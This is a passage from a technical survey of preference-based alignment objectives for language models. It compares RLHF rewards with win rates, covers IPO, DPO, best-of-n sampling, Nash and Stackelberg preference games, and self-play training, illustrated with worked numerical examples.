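|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (ordinary win rate) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Logit (RLHF under Bradley–Terry) | 5.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Logarithm | 12.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the logit, raising a response's win rate from 90 to 99 per cent counts almost six times as much as raising it from 50 to 60 per cent. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this may be undesirable. This weighting is hard to defend if the aim is to produce responses that more people prefer, but it makes more sense if near-unanimous preferences indicate large differences in value.

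The ordinary win rate is easy to estimate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that the result of one comparison between sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of the win rate. If people prefer y to y' with probability 0.8, a vote recorded as 1 for y and 0 for y' has an expected value of 0.8. A developer can therefore sample pairs of responses from the policy and its opponent, collect one vote on each pair and average the votes. With 1,000 independent votes, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. This method works whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

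The same approach fails for the logit, because the log-odds of a single vote are plus or minus infinity. Whatever numbers a developer assigns to a win and a loss, their average is a linear function of P. The ordinary win rate is therefore the only h-win rate, up to shifting and rescaling, that she can estimate without bias from one vote per pair. RLHF avoids this limit by fitting a reward model, which relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

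### When reward and win rate disagree

Sometimes the choice of h makes no difference. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the response with the highest reward is more likely than any other to beat a given opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a policy that always writes this response maximises every h-win rate, provided there is no KL penalty and the policy is free to write any response.

A real model is not always free in this sense. Suppose a user asks why a program crashes. Policy A always suggests a sensible list of checks, which has a reward of 1. Policy B gives a single diagnosis, which has a reward of 10 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Right and wrong diagnoses are equally likely, and the model cannot predict which it will give. The opponent always gives an answer with a reward of 0.

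A reward objective selects B, whose average reward is 4.5 compared with 1 for A. A win-rate objective selects A, which wins σ(1), or 73 per cent, of its comparisons. B averages 63 per cent, because it wins nearly always when it is right and 27 per cent of the time when it is wrong.

B looks like the better choice if a reward of 10 means that a correct diagnosis is enormously useful. The win rate cannot reflect that usefulness, because B's win rate would stay below 64 per cent however useful its correct diagnoses became. But the reward was inferred from choices, and a reward of 10 over the opponent means that people choose the diagnosis about 22,000 times for every time they choose the alternative. No ordinary dataset could distinguish this from a reward of 7, which means a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. Even a perfectly measured reward would show only how consistently people choose, and a developer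 has to assume that this reflects how much they benefit. Still, measurement error cannot explain the whole disagreement between the two objectives. B has the higher average reward whenever the reward for a correct diagnosis is above 3, and a developer could measure the corresponding ratio of about 20 to 1.

The choice of opponent also matters here, even though preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. A developer who measures both policies against the weak opponent will choose A, but people shown one answer from each policy would pick B's 56 per cent of the time.

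Munos and colleagues give an example in which the two objectives disagree because of a constraint on the policy. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must write the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Writing the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third gives the highest average reward, 0.73. Always writing the third response gives 0.69, but it narrowly beats that mixture, 50 times out of 99. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can act like such a constraint, so the disagreement can arise in regularised training.

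### Adding a KL penalty

Azar and colleagues studied h-win rates with a KL penalty before Zhang and Ranganath's theorem. They write Ψ for h and call the approach Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. Its objective is to maximise

E[h(P(y beats y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from a fixed opponent.

To solve it, define w(y) as the average of h(P(y beats y')) over the opponent's responses. Since the opponent is fixed, w(y) is a fixed number for each response, and the objective becomes E[w(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the RLHF objective with w in place of the reward, so the same derivation gives the optimal policy:

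π ∝ π_ref · exp(w/τ).

If h is the logit function and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, w(y) equals the reward r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF. For the ordinary win rate, w(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the opponent.

A win-rate objective with a fixed opponent therefore also gives every response a single score. Unlike an RLHF reward, this score is the probability that the response beats the opponent's, so it always lies between 0 and 1. This range limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. At τ = 1, the objective can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most e, or about 2.7, while a reward gap of 10 would multiply them by about 22,000.

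In the example with three responses, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the win rates over the uniform reference policy are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Using these win rates as w gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ | Win rate over reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Win-rate objective, τ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
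| Reward objective, τ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Although the reward objective doesn't directly optimize win rate, it achieves the higher win rate because it moves much further from the reference policy. The best and worst responses differ by 2 in reward but only 0.41 in win rate, so the same τ restrains the win-rate objective about five times as strongly. Reducing its τ to 0.204 produces exactly the reward objective's policy. Comparing the objectives at equal τ is therefore misleading. Beirami and colleagues describe the usual practice as comparing win rates at the same KL divergence.

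In this example, the two objectives give the same policy at equal KL divergence because both the rewards and the win rates are evenly spaced. If the rewards were 0, 1 and 5, the gaps between neighbouring rewards would be 1 and 4, while the gaps between neighbouring win rates would be about 0.16 and 0.41. These gaps are in different proportions, so no value of τ would make the two policies match. At equal KL divergence, the win-rate objective would then give the higher win rate, because its optimum has the highest win rate of any policy that close to the reference.

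### Learning a win rate directly from votes

Azar and colleagues prefer a bounded h mainly because unanimous preferences make the KL penalty ineffective when h is the logit. If everyone prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy gives y' zero probability, however large τ is.

Unanimity is common in small samples. If people prefer y with probability 0.8, three votes will all favour it 51 per cent of the time. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one vote, so they are always unanimous. DPO can therefore push a response's probability towards zero after it loses a single comparison. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the KL penalty effective.

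Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), uses the ordinary win rate and trains on the comparisons directly. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy shows that, for any two responses, it must satisfy

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) = (w(y) − w(y'))/τ.

The developer doesn't know w, but she can minimise the average over the dataset of

[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2τ)]².

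Every comparison has the same target, 1/(2τ). A response that wins some comparisons and loses others pulls the policy in both directions, and these pulls balance at the gaps that the win-rate objective requires. Azar and colleagues prove this without assuming Bradley–Terry. Their proof does assume that both responses in a pair are sampled independently from the same policy, which serves as the opponent, and that this policy and the reference policy give nonzero probability to the same set of responses.

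Suppose there are only two responses, y and y', and y always beats y'. If the reference policy is uniform and also generates the pairs, y has a win rate of three-quarters, because half its comparisons are against itself and each counts as half a win. The IPO policy generates y with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 99 per cent at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy generates y every time, whatever the value of τ.

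Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on small problems. In one, they used three responses, with each pair compared once and the results giving a consistent ranking. The DPO policy learned to produce only the top response at every τ they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. These experiments show what the losses do when training continues for long enough. They are weaker evidence about language models, which developers usually train on preference data for only a few passes and which generalise from one response to another.

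One of Azar and colleagues' explanations also seems wrong. In a problem with four responses and τ = 0.1, DPO favoured a response that beats one rival 99 per cent of the time and loses to the other two 75 per cent of the time. IPO favoured one that beats every rival 75 per cent of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99 per cent win rate. But if all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average win rate, which is higher for IPO's choice (0.69 compared with 0.50). With a uniform reference policy, DPO's exact optimum should also favour IPO's choice, so DPO's observed preference probably comes from the sampled data or the training.

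### When a lower loss means fewer wins

If a developer maximises a win rate directly, improving the objective always improves the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call this *win rate-correspondence* and show that DPO lacks it.

One reason is that the DPO loss ignores responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often and almost never produces C, which is terrible. The dataset contains only A and B, and people prefer A 80 per cent of the time. At τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy is four times as likely to produce A as B. A policy that produces A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that produces A 8 per cent of the time, B 2 per cent and C 90 per cent. The second policy is far worse than the reference policy. IPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on probability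 ratios between responses in the dataset.

Fresh samples from the current policy would expose the problem with C but would not fully restore the correspondence. In another of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the loss uses fresh samples and the true preference probabilities.

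| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Win rate over reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | just over 70 per cent | 0.86 |
| 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69 per cent | 0.87 |

Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the loss, but it also lowers the win rate and increases the KL divergence. The DPO loss measures how well the policy's implied rewards predict people's choices, so it can fall while the policy's responses get worse. The conflict disappears at the exact optimum, which is the same for DPO and RLHF under Bradley–Terry, but in practice training stops before reaching it. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by their win rates rather than their DPO losses.

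A simpler method discards the rejected responses and fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen ones. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the best fit to the chosen responses is

π(y) = 2 · π_ref(y) · w(y),

where w(y) is again the response's win rate over the reference policy. The factor of 2 appears because w averages 0.5 over the reference policy's own responses. The new policy's win rate is therefore 2 · E[w(y)²], with y drawn from the reference policy. Rewriting the average square in terms of the variance gives Zhang and Ranganath's formula for one prompt:

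win rate = 0.5 + 2 · Var[w(y)].

When there are several prompts, the variance is averaged over them. In the three-response example, the variance is about 0.028, so the win rate rises to 0.555. The new policy produces y₀, y₁ and y₂ with probabilities 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47.

The formula shows that this method needs a reference policy whose responses vary in how much people like them. If people like them all equally, the variance is zero and fine-tuning does not raise the win rate. One round cannot raise the win rate above two-thirds, because a chosen response is at most the better of two samples, and a third sample from the reference policy has a one-in-three chance of being the best of all three. Zhang and Ranganath show that a filter can do better if it keeps fewer responses and its choices follow the win rate closely.

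### Why best-of-n sampling does so well

Best-of-n sampling takes this selection further by returning the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. Suppose scores never tie and the higher-scoring response always wins. The reference policy's own response is then one more sample from the same distribution, and each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only reduce this win rate.

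The formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had long used for the KL divergence of best-of-n, is an upper bound. It is accurate only if each response is rare enough that repeats are unlikely. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-n look worse than it was.

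*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n achieves nearly the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. The reason can be seen from each response's rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that it beats. A random response from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n · u^(n−1), or n · exp((n − 1) · log u), so it behaves like RLHF with log u as the reward and τ = 1/(n − 1). The win-rate objective uses u itself as the reward. For the best responses, u is close to 1 and log u is close to u − 1, so the two policies favour them in almost the same way.

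The table compares best-of-n with the exact win-rate optimum, assuming no ties and very rare individual responses.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence of best-of-n | Lowest KL divergence for that win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 per cent | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 94 per cent | 1.835 | 1.833 |

By n = 16, the difference has almost vanished. Best-of-n also does well in the three-response example, where responses are common and preferences are noisy. With n = 2 its win rate is 0.591, and no policy with the same KL divergence exceeds 0.593.

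The drawback of best-of-n is that it generates n responses for every one that a user reads. Gui and colleagues therefore train a model to imitate the output of best-of-n while generating only one response. Meta similarly used selected responses as training examples for Llama 2.

Whether best-of-n is a good method depends partly on the objective. Earlier theoretical work by Huang and colleagues measured the average true reward and found best-of-n suboptimal compared with a more complicated method that penalises unlikely responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the win rate instead. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the reward model puts most pairs of typical responses in the right order. Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse than a penalised version of best-of-n that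 Sriraman and Block propose. Still, n must be chosen carefully. When Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tried best-of-n on school mathematics problems, the scores kept rising with n after accuracy had started to fall.

Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate because developers never observe a true reward, only comparisons. They doubt that these comparisons reveal meaningful scores rather than just an order. Their proof still assumes that each response has a true score, although only the order of the scores matters. It therefore doesn't apply to Condorcet cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

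## The case for a policy that no rival beats

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, training against an opponent that always writes C produces a policy that writes B, which loses to A 60 per cent of the time. If the developer then made B the opponent, training would produce A, and she could stop there because nothing beats A. But repeatedly training a policy to beat the last one doesn't always reach a policy that nothing beats. Munos and colleagues show this with an old puzzle about dice. Suppose responses have qualities from 1 to 9 and everyone prefers the better of any two. One policy writes responses of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second writes 1, 6 and 8, and a third writes 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five pairings out of nine. A developer who kept replacing her policy with one that beats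 it could cycle through these three, even though a single score explains every preference.

Munos and colleagues also trained a summarisation model against a fixed opponent, the model it started from. According to a PaLM 2 judge, the trained model beat the starting model 94 per cent of the time, but it beat an RLHF model only 15 per cent of the time and a model trained by self-play only 21 per cent. This is weaker evidence against fixed opponents than it looks, because a policy that specialises in beating the starting model should do so more often than other policies, yet the RLHF and self-play models beat that model 99 and 98 per cent of the time. The starting model may have been too easy to beat for the policy to learn much.

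### The preference game

Munos (2024), in *NashLLMs*, proposes a more demanding sequence. Each new policy has to win or tie against all the earlier ones, and the last has to do so against every possible policy. Finding that last policy amounts to solving a game. One player chooses a policy π and receives P(π beats π'), while the other chooses π' and receives 1 − P(π beats π'). Since the two payoffs always add up to one, the game is *constant-sum*. The first player looks for the policy with the best worst case:

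maximise over π the minimum over π' of P(π beats π').

A solution is an *equilibrium policy*. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

The value of this game is one half. Whichever player chooses second can copy the other's policy, and every policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself, so neither player can guarantee more than one half by choosing first. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the order of choosing makes no difference when there are finitely many responses and players may randomise. Each player can therefore guarantee one half, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. If the policy can write any response to any prompt, this holds for each prompt separately.

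The argument works because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games that replace the win probability P with some function h(P). If h is the logarithm, a tie is worth log(1/2), but a policy that mixes two unevenly matched responses scores less than that against itself. Copying the opponent's policy therefore no longer guarantees a tie.

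The idea is much older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces it to the voting theorist Germain Kreweras and notes that others rediscovered it several times. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and some machine-learning papers call it a von Neumann winner.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two responses tie, an equilibrium policy always writes the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, in which case the equilibrium is unique. Cycles among the other responses don't change this. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium policy always writes the fourth. Without a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium policy has to randomize among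 at least three responses.

### What the KL penalty changes

There can be many equilibrium policies. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two will do. Munos and colleagues remove this ambiguity by charging both players for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium policy. In a constant-sum game, any equilibrium policy is a best reply to any other. The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in π, so there is only one best reply to each opponent, and any two equilibrium policies must be identical.

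The formula for a fixed opponent, π ∝ π_ref · exp(w/τ), also holds here, except that w(y) is now the rate at which y beats π itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose better options more often but not always.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee that no rival beats the equilibrium policy, which is strictly true only without a penalty. With one, the equilibrium policy still cannot lose on the penalised payoff, but it can lose a plain comparison to a rival that moves further from the reference policy. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the equilibrium policy writes the three responses with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. A policy that always writes the best response beats it 68 per cent of the time.

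### When the equilibrium maximises reward

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response more than half the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy and the reward-maximising policy therefore both always produce that response, and a developer who aims for the equilibrium loses nothing if a reward turns out to explain people's choices. With a penalty, the two policies generally differ, as win-rate and reward-maximising policies do when the opponent is fixed.

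They can also differ when majorities rank the responses consistently but preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank y₁ above y₂ above y₃, and three rank y₃ above y₁ above y₂. The equilibrium policy always writes y₃, which wins both its comparisons by three votes to two. A fitted reward favours y₁, which everyone prefers to y₂ and has the best average rank. Liu and colleagues regard y₃ as the better choice because a majority prefers it to each alternative, although two of the five labellers rank it last and none ranks y₁ last.

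### A small change in the population

Munos and colleagues' main argument for the equilibrium concerns people who disagree. Their example has three responses and three types of person. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs and chooses between them at random. The types make up 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population, so

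- P(y₂ beats y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2
- P(y₁ beats y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4
- P(y₃ beats y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

When ε is small, these preferences form a cycle. If every pair is equally common in the data, a fitted reward ranks the responses by their average win rates, which are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward always writes y₁ if ε is slightly positive and y₂ if ε is slightly negative. Munos warns that one data point can change such a policy radically.

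The equilibrium policy changes smoothly with ε. Each response must win exactly half its comparisons against the policy, since otherwise some rival could beat it. Solving these conditions gives probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2 for both y₁ and y₂, and 1/3 − ε for y₃. As ε goes from −0.03 to 0.03, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ each rise from about 0.32 to 0.35, while that of y₃ falls from about 0.36 to 0.30.

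The contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. For small ε, the fitted rewards are approximately ε, −ε and 0. With the penalty included, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy that maximizes the reward objective gives the responses probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, which are close to uniform. The policy switches abruptly only if τ is very small compared with ε.

The equilibrium policy does not always change gradually as preferences change. If there are only two responses and 51 per cent of people prefer the first, the policy always gives the first, but it switches entirely to the second if that share falls to 49 per cent. The equilibrium changes gradually in Munos and colleagues' example because the preferences form a cycle.

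They also argue that the mixture reflects the diversity of the population, with each response preferred by one type. The probabilities do equal the shares of the three types, but each type's share goes to the response that type has no opinion about: y₃ for type 1, y₂ for type 2, and y₁ for type 3. An equilibrium policy balances responses against each other so that no rival can beat it, which is different from giving each response a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it.

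### Whether a model should randomise

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that randomising is fairer. If half the population prefers one option and half prefers the other, a small error in the fitted reward can make the policy choose the same option nearly every time, leaving half the population dissatisfied. Randomising would avoid leaving any large group consistently unhappy. Liu and colleagues also argue that randomising preserves minority preferences.

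The equilibrium doesn't deliver this protection when there are only two options. If people are split exactly evenly, every policy is an equilibrium policy, including one that always writes the first option. If 51 per cent prefer one option, the equilibrium policy always writes that option, and the other 49 per cent never get what they want. The equilibrium policy has to randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and there can be a large minority even when there is one.

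Even when preferences form a cycle, randomising does little for someone who asks once. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. Any policy gives a randomly chosen user her favourite a third of the time and her last choice a third of the time. If the model always writes A, the second group always gets its last choice, whereas under the uniform equilibrium policy each group gets its last choice a third of the time. That is fairer to people who ask many such questions, but a single user gets a random response, and she may reasonably want the same answer if she asks again.

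The case for a lottery also depends on what a preference probability means. Most authors read P(y beats y') as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that it should represent one decision maker's probability of preferring y. On that reading, there are no groups to treat fairly, so the only reason left to randomise is to be hard to beat. A model could often avoid randomising by asking the user what she wants or by describing several options in one answer. If most people prefer the combined answer to each single option, it is a Condorcet winner and no lottery is needed.

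### Whether the hardest rival is the right one

In poker, an equilibrium strategy protects a player from real opponents who look for weaknesses. Users of a language model never encounter the rival policy from the preference game. They see a response and may compare it with one from another product, but that product's developer probably did not design it to exploit the model's weaknesses.

A developer who knows what users will compare her model with can win more often by training against that than by preparing for the worst case. In the example with three types of person and ε = 0, the uniform equilibrium policy wins exactly half its comparisons against every policy. If the reference policy always writes y₁, a policy that always writes y₂ beats it two-thirds of the time. Preparing for the worst case makes more sense if the developer doesn't know what her model will be compared with, or if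 competitors will release new models after hers.

A single win rate also combines everything people care about into one number. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) considers preferences on several objectives at once and replaces the equilibrium policy with a "Blackwell winner", a policy meant to bring the results across the objectives within a target set. A developer can then ask for adequate results on each objective, but she has to choose the target set.

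The constant-sum payoff is also a strong simplification. If both policies become equally more helpful, their payoffs stay at one half, although every user is better off. *GTAlign* (2025) instead treats the user and the assistant as the players. In its example, a user who expects a quick direct answer has no reason to write a detailed question, and an assistant that receives a vague question does best to answer directly. Both would be better off if the user gave more detail and the assistant added follow-up questions to a good answer, but a constant-sum game cannot represent this joint gain. The preference game leaves out how the assistant's behaviour changes the user's, though it can still be a valid way to compare responses.

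### Letting one policy reply to the other

In the preference game, each player chooses a response without seeing the other's. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has them move in turn. A *Leader* π writes a response y, and a *Follower* ω reads it and writes a response y' that people should prefer to y. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. Both players write text, whereas in some earlier leader–follower methods the language model led and a reward model followed (surveyed in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, 2026).

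The Leader maximises, and the Follower minimises,

E[P(y beats y') + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the two coefficients set each player's penalty. Once the Leader has written y, the Follower faces a fixed opponent, so its best policy is ω ∝ ω_ref · exp(P(y' beats y)/τ_F). This doesn't depend on how the Leader chose y. Each of the Leader's responses therefore has a fixed score s(y), which is its win rate against the Follower's best reply plus the Follower's penalty. The Leader's best policy is π ∝ π_ref · exp(s/τ_L), and the solution is unique. Pásztor and colleagues leave the Follower's penalty out of s(y) in their proof, but Formenti and colleagues include it and reach the same conclusion.

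Without penalties, s(y) is y's lowest probability of beating any single response. The Leader picks the response with the highest score and has no reason to randomise. The table shows how this differs from the other objectives when 40 per cent of people rank A above B above C, 35 per cent rank B above C above A, and 25 per cent rank C above A above B. For the reward, it assumes that all pairs are equally common.

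| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Lowest win rate against another response | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Reward-optimal policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Leader | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pásztor and colleagues object to the simultaneous game because its randomness is undesirable when users need consistent answers, and because two players who keep adapting to each other can be slow to converge. The Leader avoids the randomness but is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every rival, since always writing A loses to C 60 per cent of the time. The Leader's choice also jumps from A to B if the second group grows larger than the first, which is the kind of instability that Munos and colleagues criticised in rewards.

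The Follower is useful after training because it can revise a response that a user rejects. Pásztor and colleagues return to the example of three equal groups, with a user who keeps asking until she gets her favourite response. Two independent samples from the equilibrium policy include it 56 per cent of the time, and three include it 70 per cent of the time. With a Leader and a Follower, the chances rise to 67 and 100 per cent, because the Follower moves to the next response in the cycle each time. Much of this advantage comes from seeing the previous answer, and any policy that avoided repeating itself would do equally well.

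In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and used a preference model to judge the results. The Leader beat the original model 73 per cent of the time and an RLHF model 61 per cent, but it only tied with a model trained towards the Nash equilibrium, at 50.3 per cent. The Follower's revisions beat the Nash model 59 per cent of the time and the Leader's own responses 60.5 per cent. The Nash model's revisions beat its first answers only 49 per cent of the time, so asking for a revision was not enough by itself. The trained Follower could also improve other models' answers, and it needed no intervention from people or a judge between the two attempts.

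A larger experiment started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures a win rate with GPT-4 as the judge. After a correction for response length, the Leader scored 35 per cent and the Follower 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a DPO model with the same starting point. Without the correction, the DPO model was ahead with 40 per cent, against 26 for the Leader and 34 for the Follower. The Follower's accuracy on checkable instructions, such as a required format, was 62 per cent, compared with 72 for the Leader. The starting model's accuracy also fell, from 67 to 60 per cent, when it acted as the Follower, so training doesn't seem to be the cause. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may explain the drop.

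Formenti and colleagues later trained a Leader to write responses that leave little room for disagreement among five preference models, and a Follower to find replies that make those models disagree. Neither player is rewarded for winning, but a language-model judge still preferred this Leader's responses to those of a Nash-trained policy 55 per cent of the time and to those of Pásztor and colleagues' Leader 51 per cent of the time. Near-ties between small models are therefore poor evidence about which equilibrium a developer should aim for.

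## Self-play algorithms and what has been proved about them

An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, but a developer cannot train against all of them. The textbook way to solve such a game is to have two learners play each other repeatedly, which for language models means keeping two large models in memory and two training runs stable. Swamy and colleagues prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach* that a single model playing against itself is enough.

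### One model on both sides

If both players start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule, their policies stay identical throughout training. In each round, because the policies are identical, a given response wins equally often whichever player writes it, so both players receive the same feedback and make the same update. The developer can therefore train a single policy against itself.

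The learning rule has to be a *no-regret* rule. A learner's regret after T rounds is the extra amount it would have won by using the best single policy throughout:

Reg(T) = max over π of the sum over t of [P(π beats π_t) − P(π_t beats π_t)].

Under a no-regret rule, Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. In self-play, P(π_t beats π_t) is always one half. Let π_avg be the policy that picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. Dividing the definition by T gives

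max over π of P(π beats π_avg) = 1/2 + Reg(T)/T.

Therefore, no rival can beat the average policy, π_avg, by more than Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues call π_avg a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate equilibrium. The factor of two comes from adding the amounts each player could gain by switching policies, and this sum is called the *duality gap*.

A simple no-regret rule is multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)),

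where η is the learning rate. This is the optimal policy for a KL-penalised win-rate objective with τ = 1/η, if the current policy serves as both the opponent and the reference policy. Each round of self-play is thus a small win-rate problem with a fixed opponent, and the opponent changes between rounds.

Swamy and colleagues bound the error of the average policy after T rounds by 8·√(log N / T), where N is the number of possible responses and preferences range from −1 to 1. For text, even log N is large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of 100 tokens give log N ≈ 1,150, and the bound falls to 0.1 only after about seven million rounds. The error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T, if one response beats all the others by a clear margin and the others are more evenly matched among themselves.

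The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model or judge compares every pair, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. With five responses, there are ten comparisons, and a response that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use these rewards. The method needs at least two responses to every prompt. In simulated control tasks, which have no prompts, Swamy and colleagues saved effort by comparing each new attempt with a queue of recent ones.

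The reward changes from round to round because it measures success against the current policy. A reward model refitted to fresh comparisons every round changes in a similar way, and Swamy and colleagues accept that frequent refitting might also reach the equilibrium on average. In their simulation of three groups with cyclic preferences, however, a continually refitted reward model typically pushed the policy towards always choosing one option, while self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly. When they flipped some labels at random, the reward model did better in some control tasks, probably because fitting it averaged out the errors.

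### Why the latest policy can circle

The theorem applies to the average of all the policies, and the latest policy can behave very differently. In a rock–paper–scissors game where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. The table shows multiplicative weights with η = 1, starting from a policy that produces A half the time. The last two columns show how often the best rival wins.

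| Round | A | B | C | Best rival against the latest policy | Best rival against the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 67 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 17 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 72 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 76 per cent | 52 per cent |

While A is common, C wins most often and becomes more common. That favours B, and as B becomes more common, it favours A. The average policy improves because the policy spends time near each response in turn, but the latest policy gets easier to beat.

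A short calculation shows that this drift doesn't depend on the starting point. Write π* for the equilibrium policy and Z_t for the number that makes the updated probabilities sum to one. In this game, the win rates of A, B and C against any policy average exactly one half, so

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2.

Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) over the policy's own responses, whose average win rate is one half. Since the exponential is convex, log Z_t is at least η/2. The latest policy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium, and it moves away unless all three win rates are equal. A smaller learning rate slows the drift, and the guarantee for the average policy already requires a smaller rate in longer runs.

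Swamy and colleagues saw the same circling in a simulated four-legged robot. They compared its runs by where it finished, and each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it around the circle. During training, the robot's finishing point moved in full circles. Across all of training, the finishing points were spread around a ring, much as the equilibrium requires, although no single policy produced that spread.

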